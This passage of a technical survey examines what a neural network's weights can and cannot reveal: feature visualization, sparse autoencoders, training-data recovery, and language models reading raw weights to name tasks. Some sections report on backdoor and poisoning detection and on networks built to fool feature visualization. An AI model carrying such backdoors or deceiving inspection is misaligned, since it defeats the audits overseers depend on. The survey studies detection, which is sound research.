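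In a large image network, searching all possible images for one that strongly activates a neuron often produces noise that means nothing to people. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or favour images that still activate the neuron strongly after small shifts. Some search only among the outputs of an image generator trained on photographs. These restrictions all rely on assumptions about natural images, and the generator's assumptions come from the photographs it was trained on.

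In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) measured how useful the resulting images are. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of image network.) Participants studied images that strongly affect a feature, then predicted which of two other images would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with generated images, compared with 50% for guessing. They did significantly better with natural photographs, and were also faster and more confident. This was true in most layers, and for both experts and lay people.

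The result shows that an image made from the weights can be a poorer guide to ordinary behaviour than a few well-chosen samples. But the task favours photographs, because participants had to predict the response to photographs. Natural examples may not be better for predicting how a network responds to unusual images.

Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that deceive feature visualization. The images this method generates differ from photographs, so a network can contain units that tell the two apart and process them differently. Such a network behaves normally on photographs, but feature visualization produces whatever picture the designer chose. Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process generated images quite differently from natural ones.

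The misleading image does activate the neuron strongly, so it still shows something true about the weights, but it doesn't explain what the neuron does on photographs. Someone worried about inputs from an attacker might want to see such images, and would then have less reason to restrict the search to natural-looking ones.

### What a broader sample repairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several kinds of text, which would have prevented the mistake about neuron 221. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relies on this remedy in studying neurons that predict a particular next token, taking each neuron's strongest examples from at least two parts of the Pile. According to its discussion section, a neuron's strongest activations could still all come from one kind of text.

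That risk is considerable if researchers pool all their text and read only the top ten examples. For most neurons and pairs of collections in the BERT study, the ten highest activations in one collection were all larger than the ten highest in the other. The pooled top ten would then all come from one collection and hide the neuron's other meaning. Reading the top examples from each collection separately avoids this.

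Friedman and colleagues expect that grouping the vectors would produce better simplified bracket models if the sample included deeper nesting. But they warn that an important feature can account for little of the variation, even in a sample that contains it. If one feature has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, keeping only the first preserves 99% of the variance but loses the second feature entirely.

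*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the network's representations varied most, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. More data would make the estimates of variance more precise, but it would not make the hard feature's share larger. Finding out that the hard feature matters requires removing it and testing how the output changes.

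A larger sample for an autoencoder isn't necessarily a broader one. Doubling the amount of web text leaves refusals just as rare, so a refusal feature still contributes little to the average. Korznikov and colleagues studied this problem with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered almost all of them, but the other three recovered almost none.

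More text makes features more repeatable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of text with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less text already reconstructed the activations nearly as well, so their reconstruction quality did not indicate that the features would change with more text.

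Ghosh and colleagues also compared keeping activations that were far apart with keeping a random sample of the same size. Activations that were far apart included more unusual cases, and in 79% of comparisons they gave the autoencoder features that were easier to explain. But the autoencoder reconstructed activations better with the random sample, because that sample preserved how often each kind of activation occurs. Adding rare cases to a sample therefore changes the distribution that the explanation describes.

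Even unlimited data may not single out one set of features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it will end up with the same features as the data grow. Among other things, training must approach the best possible solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The copying layer from the discussion of mechanisms violates the second of these conditions when each way of splitting it suits half the inputs, because both splits then use 1.5 parts on average.

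In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. A broader sample would not settle which features the model uses if many sets of features fit the sample equally well, and it would not reveal a backdoor if it didn't contain the trigger.

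More data also can't show whether a feature came from training, since a random network can be given the same text. Heap and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results. To find out what training contributed, researchers have to run different networks on the same text.

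## What the weights record about the training data

People who think the weights are enough can reply that the data are already in them. Training adjusts the weights to fit examples, so the finished network should contain a record of the distribution those examples came from. Someone working only from the weights could recover that distribution and use it wherever an explanation needs it.

The reply holds only if training leaves traces of the data distribution in the weights, those traces are complete enough to show details such as how often two features occur together, and someone with only the weights and the architecture can read them. There is strong evidence for the first condition but much less for the other two.

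Different training data can produce the same weights, even in a very small unit. Suppose a unit computes w1x1 + w2x2 from two bits, both weights start at 0, and training teaches it to output x1. If the bits are independent, the weights end up at 1 and 0. If the bits are always equal, every update changes both weights by the same amount, and they end up at 1/2 and 1/2. Someone who knows the task and the starting point can therefore tell the two distributions apart. Someone who doesn't know the task can't, because training the unit on independent bits to output the average of x1 and x2 also gives 1/2 and 1/2. Even knowing the task doesn't reveal whether x1 was 1 in half of the independent examples or in 90% of them, because the weights 1 and 0 give zero error on every input in both cases.

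### Stored averages

Many image networks directly record statistics of their training data because they use batch normalization, which rescales each activation during training by its mean and variance over a small batch of examples. The network keeps running averages of these means and variances and uses them after training, when inputs may arrive one at a time. Anyone who downloads the network gets the averages along with the weights.

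Averages like these would be enough for the AND unit. Before the ReLU, it computes x1 + x2 − 1, which is −1, 0 or 1. The mean of this sum is 0 under all three distributions considered earlier, but its variance is 1/2 for independent bits, 1 for equal bits and 0 for bits that are never both 1. The probability that both bits are 1 is

(variance + mean² + mean) / 2,

which gives 1/4, 1/2 and 0. These are the average outputs that the unit's weights and bias left undetermined.

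The calculation works because the sum has only three possible values. It would fail for the neuron ReLU(3x1 + 4x2). The mean and variance of that neuron's weighted sum were the same for independent inputs as in the coin example, but its average output was different. Most large language models use other kinds of normalization, which calculate their statistics from the current input and store no such averages.

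### Tokens that training rarely used

A language model's weights keep some record of how often each token occurred in the training data. Developers usually choose the vocabulary before training, from a separate, smaller body of text, so some tokens hardly ever appear in the training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found these tokens by looking at the embedding matrix.

When a token is absent from a batch of text, only weight decay changes its input embedding, shrinking it slightly. If each step shrinks it by one part in 100,000, for example, less than 1% of its original length remains after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding stays at its starting value, which is typically small too. In models that use the same matrix for input and output, every step also changes the vectors of unused tokens, because the model learns to give those tokens low scores.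 For these models, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each token's vector aligns with those of tokens known to be unused.

The method could be checked on OLMo, a language model, because its training data are public. The method's measures tracked how many times each token had occurred in those data, over counts spanning ten orders of magnitude. The token tables of Elhage and colleagues lack this frequency information.

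The traces also differ between models that share a vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-NeoX 20B came from the same collection of text as its training data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 rarely trained tokens in that model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo, which uses the same vocabulary but was trained on other text. To confirm tokens, they ran each model on the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, using prompts that normally make a model repeat a token, and counted the tokens that received a probability below 1%. In OLMo, this method found over 90% of the tokens identified by testing the whole vocabulary.

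*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* examines the weights of GPT-oss for evidence of its training data, which OpenAI has not published. About 936 of the model's roughly 200,000 tokens have very short embeddings, probably because they never occurred in training. These are reserved tokens and certain single bytes, so their absence reveals little about the text OpenAI used. Long embeddings are harder to interpret. Some of the longest belong to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, and these phrases are unlikely to be common in the training data. Determining whether such a phrase appeared in training required querying the model, for example by asking what the phrase means.

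The weights alone give the length of each embedding, but matching an embedding to its token requires the vocabulary, so this is a labelled reading. Using the length to infer whether a token appeared in the training data also requires assumptions about how training treated unused tokens.

### Recovering training examples

A network's weights can also record some of the training examples themselves. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognisable training images from small classifiers. Each classifier had learned from 500 images to separate animals from vehicles, or odd digits from even ones.

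Their method uses a theorem about classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Under certain conditions, long training brings the weights, apart from their overall size, towards a solution of

θ = λ1y1∇Φ(x1) + λ2y2∇Φ(x2) + ….

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and xi and yi are the i-th training example and its label. The gradient ∇Φ(xi) is the change in the weights that would raise the network's output on that example fastest. The coefficients λi are never negative, and are positive only for examples on the margin, which the network classifies least confidently. The trained weights are therefore a sum of contributions from individual examples, and Haim and colleagues searched for images that would produce this sum.

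The system has one equation for every weight. Haim and colleagues' classifier for color images has about 4.1 million weights, while 500 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns. This makes recovery plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers say it isn't entirely clear why their search finds real training images, since other solutions may exist.

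The conditions also made the training images easier to recover. The classifiers made no mistakes on these images, the first layer's weights started very close to zero, and training made a million passes through the images. Recovery became harder as the number of training images grew. A follow-up, *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023), extended the method to classifiers with more than two classes and to networks with ordinary starting weights, provided they were trained with weight decay.

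The recovered images are a biased sample of the training data. Examples away from the margin have a coefficient of zero in the sum, so the method can't find them. The sample therefore favors the animals and vehicles that were hardest to tell apart. The search also produced images that were only noise, and Haim and colleagues identified the successes by comparing the output with the real training images, which someone with only the weights doesn't have.

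Text is harder to recover this way than images, because a search can't adjust tokens gradually as it can pixels. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, instead looked for existing text that could stand in for the unknown data. They studied finetuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller dataset, and assumed access to the weights from before and after finetuning. The difference between the two gives the direction in which finetuning moved the weights. They searched a public collection for texts whose combined gradients point in that direction.

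They tested the selection by training a new model on it. The selected texts came from Wikipedia, and the finetuned model labelled them. The table gives the accuracy after training on 1,000 random texts, on 1,000 selected texts, and on the real finetuning data.

| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
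| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

For a model finetuned on web documents, the selected texts reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 3.3 to 2.3. The real data reduced it to 2.0.

The selected texts work much better than random ones, but they are only slightly more similar to the real data. On a measure of how far apart two datasets are in meaning, the random texts for the news task were 1.11 from the real data and the selected texts were 1.07. Morris and colleagues also tested the measure on texts taken from the real data and got 0.69. Their method recovers text that has a similar effect on the weights but can have quite different content.

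The result also depends on the collection the candidates come from. For the encyclopedia topics, accuracy was 11% when the candidates were film reviews and 60% when they came from the same source as the real data. The method needs the earlier weights, a suitable collection and a program to run the model, so it uses much more than the final weights alone.

### Many datasets, the same weights

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, show that the equation used by Haim and colleagues can have infinitely many solutions. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose output is θ·x. The gradient for each example is the example itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of the training examples on the margin. If the only training example is (1, 0), labelled +1, long training gives weights that point in the direction (1, 0). Training on (1, 5) and (1, −5), both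 labelled +1, gives the same direction because their average is (1, 0), and so does training on (1, 1000) and (1, −1000) with the same labels.

Refael and colleagues prove that similar changes are possible in ReLU networks. One can split an example into two, one on each side of it, if both activate the same neurons as the original and the network classifies them the same way. One can also merge two examples into one between them, if they have the same label and activate the same neurons. In a two-layer network, the alternatives can be arbitrarily far from the real data if the training data leave some direction of the input space unused, such as a pixel that is 0 in every training image.

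Knowing something about the data excludes many of the alternatives. If the inputs are pixels with values between −1 and 1, (1, 1000) isn't a possible image. Haim and colleagues used this range in their search. When Refael and colleagues searched with weaker knowledge of the range, on both artificial data and photographs, they found images further from the real ones.

They also conclude that longer training makes networks less vulnerable to this kind of recovery, whereas Haim and colleagues found that it improved the recovered images. The two results may be compatible, because the first analysis assumed no knowledge of the data, while Haim and colleagues' search used the pixel range, which did not come from the weights.

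*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can produce identical weights, to the precision that a computer stores, because different small batches can have nearly the same average gradient. So no one can prove from the weights alone which examples a model was trained on, or that it no longer depends on certain examples.

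This objection is stronger against recovering examples than against recovering a distribution. Two sets of cat photographs with no picture in common might give the same weights because both are typical of cat photographs, and either set would show what kind of images the network had learned from. But for the linear classifier, no inspection of the weights can distinguish a single training point at (1, 0) from a pair of points 2,000 units apart, even though these are very different distributions. Likewise, the unit with weights 1/2 and 1/2 could have been trained on bits that were equal or on bits that were independent.

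Even a complete record would describe only the training distribution, not the inputs that the network receives in use.

### Accuracy without test data

Some researchers predict facts about a network directly from statistics of its weights, without recovering the training data. Accuracy is a demanding test case because it is an average over a distribution of inputs. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights. They trained about 30,000 on each of four image collections, with widely varying training settings. For each collection, they fitted a predictor to half of the networks and tested it on the rest.

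The best predictors used 56 numbers per network: the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights in each of four layers, and the same statistics for the biases. They explained more than 98% of the variation in test accuracy on all four collections of networks. Predictors that received all 4,970 weights did slightly worse.

These numbers can't determine accuracy by themselves. Shuffling the weights within each layer leaves all 56 numbers the same but usually breaks the network. Swapping the labels of two digits in the test data would lower a good classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points without changing its weights. The predictor works because the networks it is used on were trained in the ordinary way and are tested on images like their training images. Unterthiner and colleagues deliberately limit the task to weights that training can produce, and they acknowledge that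 the predictions "implicitly" depend on the training set.

Some of what the predictor learned carries over to other data. When Unterthiner and colleagues fitted a predictor to networks trained on one dataset and applied it to networks trained on another, it ordered roughly 80–90% of pairs of networks correctly by accuracy. The predicted accuracies were often wrong, because the datasets differ in difficulty. Most networks for handwritten digits were over 60% accurate, while the best for small grayscale photographs reached only about 55%. On much larger networks with a different architecture, a predictor ordered between 64% and 80% of pairs correctly by test accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

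*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) used formulas from a theory of weight matrices instead of a predictor fitted to thousands of networks. Its WeightWatcher tool calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W, which show how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. In many trained networks, the number of eigenvalues near a value λ falls roughly as λ^(−α), so doubling λ cuts the number to about a quarter if α is 2 and to about 1/64 if α is 6. The theory associates a small α with matrices that have captured correlations in the data at many scales, and so with better models.

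Martin and colleagues compared such measures with the published accuracies of hundreds of models. In a series of 19 image classifiers with related architectures, a measure that combines α with the largest eigenvalue ranked about 94% of pairs correctly. The same measure failed on two OpenAI language models with the same number of layers. GPT, trained on poorer data, got a better score than GPT-2 small because some of its matrices had unusually small eigenvalues. α alone ranked the two correctly, since GPT had exponents of up to 12 and GPT-2 small had none above 6.

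These calculations use no training or test data, but judging whether a value is good still requires comparing it with other networks. Some layers in one accurate series of image classifiers have exponents of around 8, which Martin and colleagues would normally take as a sign of poor training. They advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

### Readers trained on other networks

A network can also learn to extract information from the weights of other networks. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) retrained the last part of an image classifier 60,000 times, each time to distinguish one of 1,000 kinds of image from the rest. It then trained a second network, using thousands of labeled examples, to identify that kind from the retrained weights. The second network was right 71% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, so the weights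 contained a good deal of information about the task.

The reader did much less well on networks that had learned to recognise two kinds of image instead of one. Both kinds were among its ten most likely answers in only 8% of cases. Atkinson also rearranged the neurons in some networks without rearranging their connections to match, which should scramble what the networks do. The reader's accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so it had relied partly on statistics that have little to do with a network's behaviour. A general language model that has not been trained to read weights may answer from its own expectations instead. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs when asked about the training language of small models, only some of which had learned from English.

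The Weight Oracles of Kabra and colleagues combine a language model with training on other networks. In the first phase, they tested whether a language model can calculate with raw weights. The model's accuracy at simulating an MLP block in a single pass stalled at 45%. A classifier that used only the vector entering the block and ignored the MLP's weights would have scored 45.1%, so the model had learned to answer without using the weights.

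In the simulator that reached 99% accuracy, the language model only multiplies a weight matrix by a vector, and ordinary code does the rest. Each run of the target network takes five passes of the language model. This shows a language model can extract exact quantities from weights it hasn't seen before. The simulator doesn't need a distribution of inputs because someone supplies each one, but for the same reason it doesn't summarize what the network does across inputs.

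In the second phase, the oracle answers questions such as how large certain weights are and whether the network seems to have learned a shortcut. The researchers combine its answers into the suspicion score. Across four kinds of backdoor, this score was higher for a backdoored network than for a clean one 81% of the time. In the same test, a detector built by hand from statistics of the weights did slightly better than the oracle on the kind of backdoor it suited best, with 93% against 89%. On another kind it fell to 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The oracle stayed between 74% and 89% on all four.

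The oracle's false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. When set to catch 94% of the easiest kind of backdoored network, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had backdoors, it would flag about nine of them along with 198 clean networks.

The oracle was trained on thousands of other small transformers, and it never receives example inputs for the network it examines, or even that network's token embeddings. When its output describes a network's weights as "large", that means large compared with the networks in its training. Unterthiner's predictor and Atkinson's reader depend on their collections of networks in the same way. These methods replace a distribution over inputs with a distribution over trained networks, which can be just as unrepresentative. A harmless network could look suspicious because its developer used unusual training settings, and a backdoored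 network could go unnoticed if its weights resemble those of clean networks.

Replacing one distribution with the other is practical for networks of about 2,000 parameters, which researchers can train by the thousand. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding complete weight matrices to a language model will take too much computation beyond a few million parameters. Researchers also cannot train thousands of large language models just to learn what a normal one looks like.

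## What the inputs and outputs stand for

Even if someone recovered a network's training data from its weights, each example would be a list of numbers with one more number as its label. Nothing in the lists would show whether the numbers were pixels, blood tests or sensor readings. The weights fix how a network's inputs, hidden units and outputs relate to one another, but there is a short argument that they can't show what the inputs and outputs stand for.

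### The relabelling argument

Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W2 ReLU(W1x + b1) + b2.

Let P be a matrix that puts the input coordinates in a new order, so that Px contains the same numbers as x in different positions. Reordering the columns of W1 to match gives W1Pᵀ. Because PᵀP leaves every vector unchanged,

W1Pᵀ(Px) = W1x.

Every hidden unit receives the same sum as before, so the new network's output for Px equals the old network's output for x. Similarly, reordering the rows of W2 and the entries of b2 only reorders the outputs. Reordering the inputs and labels in the test data to match keeps the accuracy the same.

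Someone who has only the weights of a fire alarm's neural network can tell that one input counts three times as much as the other, but they have to look at the wiring to learn whether the heavier input is the smoke sensor or the heat sensor.

Some reorderings matter more than others. The earlier XOR network adds two bits if it also outputs the value of its AND unit. If h1 is the AND unit and h2 is ReLU(x1 + x2), the outputs are y1 = h1, the carry digit, and y2 = h2 − 2h1, the last digit of the sum.

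| Change to the weights | (y1, y2) for 0 + 0 | (y1, y2) for 0 + 1 | (y1, y2) for 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Swap the hidden units in both layers | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Swap the outputs | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Swap only the second layer's columns | (0, 0) | (1, −2) | (2, −3) |

Swapping the hidden units in both layers does not change what the network computes. Swapping the outputs gives an equally good adder, provided the user knows that the digits have changed places. Swapping only the second layer's columns gives each hidden unit the other's outgoing weights, and the network is then no longer an adder, however its outputs are labeled.

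Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, use the last kind of swap to test language models that read weights. The swap preserves many summaries of each layer, such as the set of values in each row, so a model that relies on those summaries would give the same answers before and after. They built 24 small networks in which a shortcut based on such summaries predicts about 95% of the original outputs. On inputs where the swap changed the network's output, Qwen3.8-27B gave the new output 90.6% of the time and the old one 1.0% of the time. With its reasoning switched off, there was no evidence that it used the weights.

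A language model can work out what a small network computes. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 448 test cases whose answers follow exactly from the weights, although it did less well on trained weights as the tasks got harder. Naming what a network computes is a further step. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a language model listed a network's action after each of 15 histories of an opponent's moves. It got the whole list right in 34 of 36 replies, but handled the strategy's name correctly in only 30.

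### Shuffled pixels, clocks and lightning

A fully connected classifier of handwritten digits has one input for each of 784 pixels. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way and reorder the first layer's columns to match, the classifier will make exactly the same mistakes as before. To a person, the shuffled digits would look like noise, and so would the eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues displayed as pictures. If training gave neighbouring pixels similar weights, a reader might use those similarities to put the pixels back in order, but even with every pixel next to its correct neighbours, the image could be mirrored.

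Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image, so their architecture specifies which pixels are neighbours. An arbitrary shuffle of the pixels would not fit this architecture, but mirroring the images and the filters together would.

Mirroring only the inputs can make a network fail. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had Astra write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. With the same weights, the network scored about 500 points on the normal board and 0.5 or less when the board was mirrored or upside down. So how well the weights suit the game depends on how somebody connects the network to the board.

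Relabelling a network's inputs and outputs can turn one task into another. A network that adds on a 12-hour clock face gives 2 for 11 + 3. With different labels, the same network calculates that the third month after November is February, or that the note three semitones above B is D. Its weights don't indicate whether it is working with hours, months or notes.

The hardest case is a network whose weights came from a random number generator but happen to match exactly those of a network trained to classify digits. The two networks would behave identically on every image, but digits played no part in producing the random one, so it is unclear whether anything in it represents a digit.

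The philosopher Donald Davidson raised the same question about people in his 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, destroying him as he stood nearby and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks home and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Davidson held that Swampman does not recognise them, because it has never met them. He also held that its words mean nothing, because it never learned them in the situations that would have given them meaning.

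History matters in some theories of content. On Ruth Millikan's account, roughly, what a state represents depends on the function it acquired through a process of selection, such as evolution or learning. Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), apply this kind of account to language models, with training as the selection process. On their view, an internal state refers to something in the world if the state carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. The trained classifier could then represent digits while its accidental twin, which has the same weights, does not, and inspecting the weights could not reveal the difference.

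Opponents of historical theories often treat Swampman as a counterexample, because they find it hard to believe that an exact copy of a thinking person has no thoughts. They need another source of content. One candidate is the correlation between a unit and things in the world that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, but that depends on the inputs and isn't in the weights either. Another is the unit's role among the other parts of the network. Only on this view could the weights determine what a unit stands for, but hours, months and notes all have the same roles in the clock example, so roles alone can't distinguish them.

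The trained network and its twin will always give the same outputs, so the dispute doesn't affect predictions, but it does affect what counts as a mistake. The unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) gives 0 when there is heat without smoke. Without any change to the formula, that output is an error if the unit is supposed to detect every fire and correct if it's supposed to respond only to heat and smoke together.

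### Games named from their weights

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that Astra can tell from a small network's raw weights what the network was trained to do. They trained networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, printed the weights as text, and asked Astra which game each network had learned. Astra had no tools and could not run anything. It named all four games, and was 99% confident about the Breakout network after reading its 17,253 weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, checked that the four prompts differed only in the weights, so Astra could only have told the networks apart by their weights.

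Astra also named the shapes that three small image generators draw and the languages that three character-level transformers were trained on. It got the languages right in all six attempts, but its confidence was only between 0.48 and 0.62 (Maier, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming*). It failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights which of two larger language models was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with whatever the user suggested. According to *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026), Astra read existing weights from the raw numbers, without running code, in only three experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights.

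The prompt in the game test labelled the parts of the input that held the player, the moving objects, the targets and the obstacles, and each first-layer weight belonged to a known square of the grid. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used a few lines of code to draw the size of these weights as heatmaps. Breakout's paddle shows up as a row along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze shows up as corridors. He expects a person could name at least three of the four games from the heatmaps.

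According to Goworek and colleagues, these pictures arise because the weights for squares where an object never appears stay small, as do the embeddings of unused tokens. The first layer is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared during training.

They repeated the test three times per game, and Astra was right in all 12 runs. When they shuffled the weights within each matrix, Astra's accuracy fell to chance. They then trained networks on three games they chose themselves. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier network, trained much less, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six but called the game a treasure hunt.

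In another of the games, an asteroid falls towards a moving spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described a player who descends past moving hazards to reach a moving target on the bottom row, and it called the game Frogger all three times. It missed that the ship fires the hazards, but the rest of the description fits both games, and the weights don't show whether the player is a frog or an asteroid. Goworek and colleagues leave open whether Astra was falling back on a familiar game or the layouts are that similar.

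Kundu gave networks without such a grid to Claude Opus 5.5. These networks play Atari games using the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input, and the prompt didn't say what any byte means. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It typically found the bytes with unusually large weights, then recalled from published lists which byte holds the position of the ball or the paddle. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but didn't recall a list that matched them, and all five of its answers were wrong.

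Kundu's test of four simple control tasks shows how strong such expectations can be. He padded all the networks to a common size, which turned out to be the natural size for the LunarLander task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When he used a second size that accidentally matched a different benchmark, Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. The other seven replies were correct, and they were the only ones that mentioned padding or unused inputs.

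His experiment with character-level transformers most clearly shows the difference between identifying a network's structure and identifying its subject. He removed the embedding and unembedding, so nothing showed which character was which. Claude could analyse the remaining matrices with code but not run them. These are the 15 runs in which it always answered "English", and in all of them it correctly included the head that copies earlier text. That head copies text regardless of what the characters stand for, so it remains recognisable when they are relabelled.

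Relabelling the characters also preserves some clues to the language, such as how many characters there are. Computer code uses more characters than romanised Japanese does, and Claude estimated that the model trained on Python code distinguished about 75–100, while the other two distinguished about 26–38. Claude still chose English despite this evidence. Astra's six correct answers in the original test suggest that a better reader can use such clues.

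Knowing what the inputs and outputs stand for helps. When Kundu included the vocabulary and the embedding matrix, Claude correctly picked the sycophantic model from the weights in all six runs, two for each of three pairs of models. It looked for the model whose late attention heads more strongly copy answer labels such as "A" and "B".

Even with token names, finding a suspicious network is easier than saying what is wrong with it. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two small language models and told it that somebody had poisoned one. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger. Astra identified this model in all ten runs when the poisoned data had been mixed in throughout training, and in seven of ten when it had been added at the end, though seven could be luck. Astra never found the trigger. When the data had been mixed in throughout, it noticed that only one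 model had trained embeddings for some very rare tokens, and it mistook those tokens for the trigger. Their embeddings had probably been trained by the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary.

### An audit of image classifiers

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed examined how much of such a reading comes from the weights and how much from the reader. He trained convolutional networks of about 125,000 parameters on five image collections: CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), cats and dogs, fast food, and SAT-6 (satellite images of six kinds of land cover). He gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights as text, with no tools and no way to run the network. In the prompt, he explained the layout of the pixels and the color channels but did not name the dataset or the classes.

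Claude did well when a fact about training left a simple trace in the numbers. Two of the networks had stopped training after only three updates, and Claude correctly inferred about three for both from the running averages of batch normalization. By default, the stored variance starts at 1, and each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new batch's variance. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains. Many stored variances were near this number, as expected if the batches themselves added little. The inference depends on knowing the software's default settings.

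Claude also found real structure in the output layer. CIFAR-10's standard class order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at outputs 2 to 7. In both CIFAR-10 networks in the first test, the most common sign pattern in the last layer's weights separated exactly these groups. Claude named the dataset with 90% and 92% confidence. When the question was reworded, it gave all ten classes in the right positions for each of two networks. In one of these replies, it explained that the weights show which outputs form pairs, but that telling cat from dog or deer from horse requires knowing the standard order.

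Ahmed then applied the relabelling argument to the outputs by moving the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude found the group in its new place but concluded that it matched the standard order, and misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. It read automobile and truck as deer and horse. It noticed that the supposed cat and dog outputs behaved like opposites and counted this as evidence against CIFAR-10, but it never considered that somebody might have renumbered the classes.

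This failure doesn't show that the weights lacked the information. The pixels and colors were still labelled, so anyone able to run the network on a photograph of a truck could have found the truck output, whatever its number. Once we know what the inputs mean, the function determines which images each output responds to. The relabelling argument leaves the meaning of the outputs completely open only when the inputs are unlabelled too. Claude couldn't run the network, and it seems to have relied on the order it remembered instead.

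Less familiar images produced similar errors. Claude mistook the Japanese characters for the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 80% and 85% confidence. It had correctly concluded that the images were grey, reasoning that three identical color channels receive identical updates, so the differences between their weights can't exceed those present at the start. The limit was 0.385, and no difference exceeded it. But two networks trained on color photographs of fast food also stayed below the limit, so staying below it doesn't show that images are grey. Claude identified the training data of all three fast-food networks as CIFAR-10 and never mentioned food.

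Claude described the satellite network's data as CIFAR-10 animal photographs with 70% confidence and got none of the six classes right. Poor training can't explain these errors, because the network was 99.57% accurate. Claude found a feature for dark green that favours output 4, and called this output "frog". The feature does respond to green and favour output 4, but the output stands for trees. Claude also found that outputs 1 and 3 are closely related, but called them cat and dog when they stand for building and road.

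Ahmed concludes that Claude combines accurate local arithmetic with expectations about well-known datasets. He found no sign that it follows signals all the way through a network, but the evidence for this is indirect. He never gave Claude an input and asked for the exact output, and he relied partly on Claude's own reports that it had only sampled the middle layers. Most of the tests, including the one with renumbered classes, were single runs with one language model. The question in that test also encouraged an answer naming a well-known dataset. Kumar and Najan's results suggest that at least some language models can follow a network's computation when the network has eight hidden units and the models have room to reason. A network with 125,000 parameters may require too much arithmetic for one reply.

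### When few labellings fit

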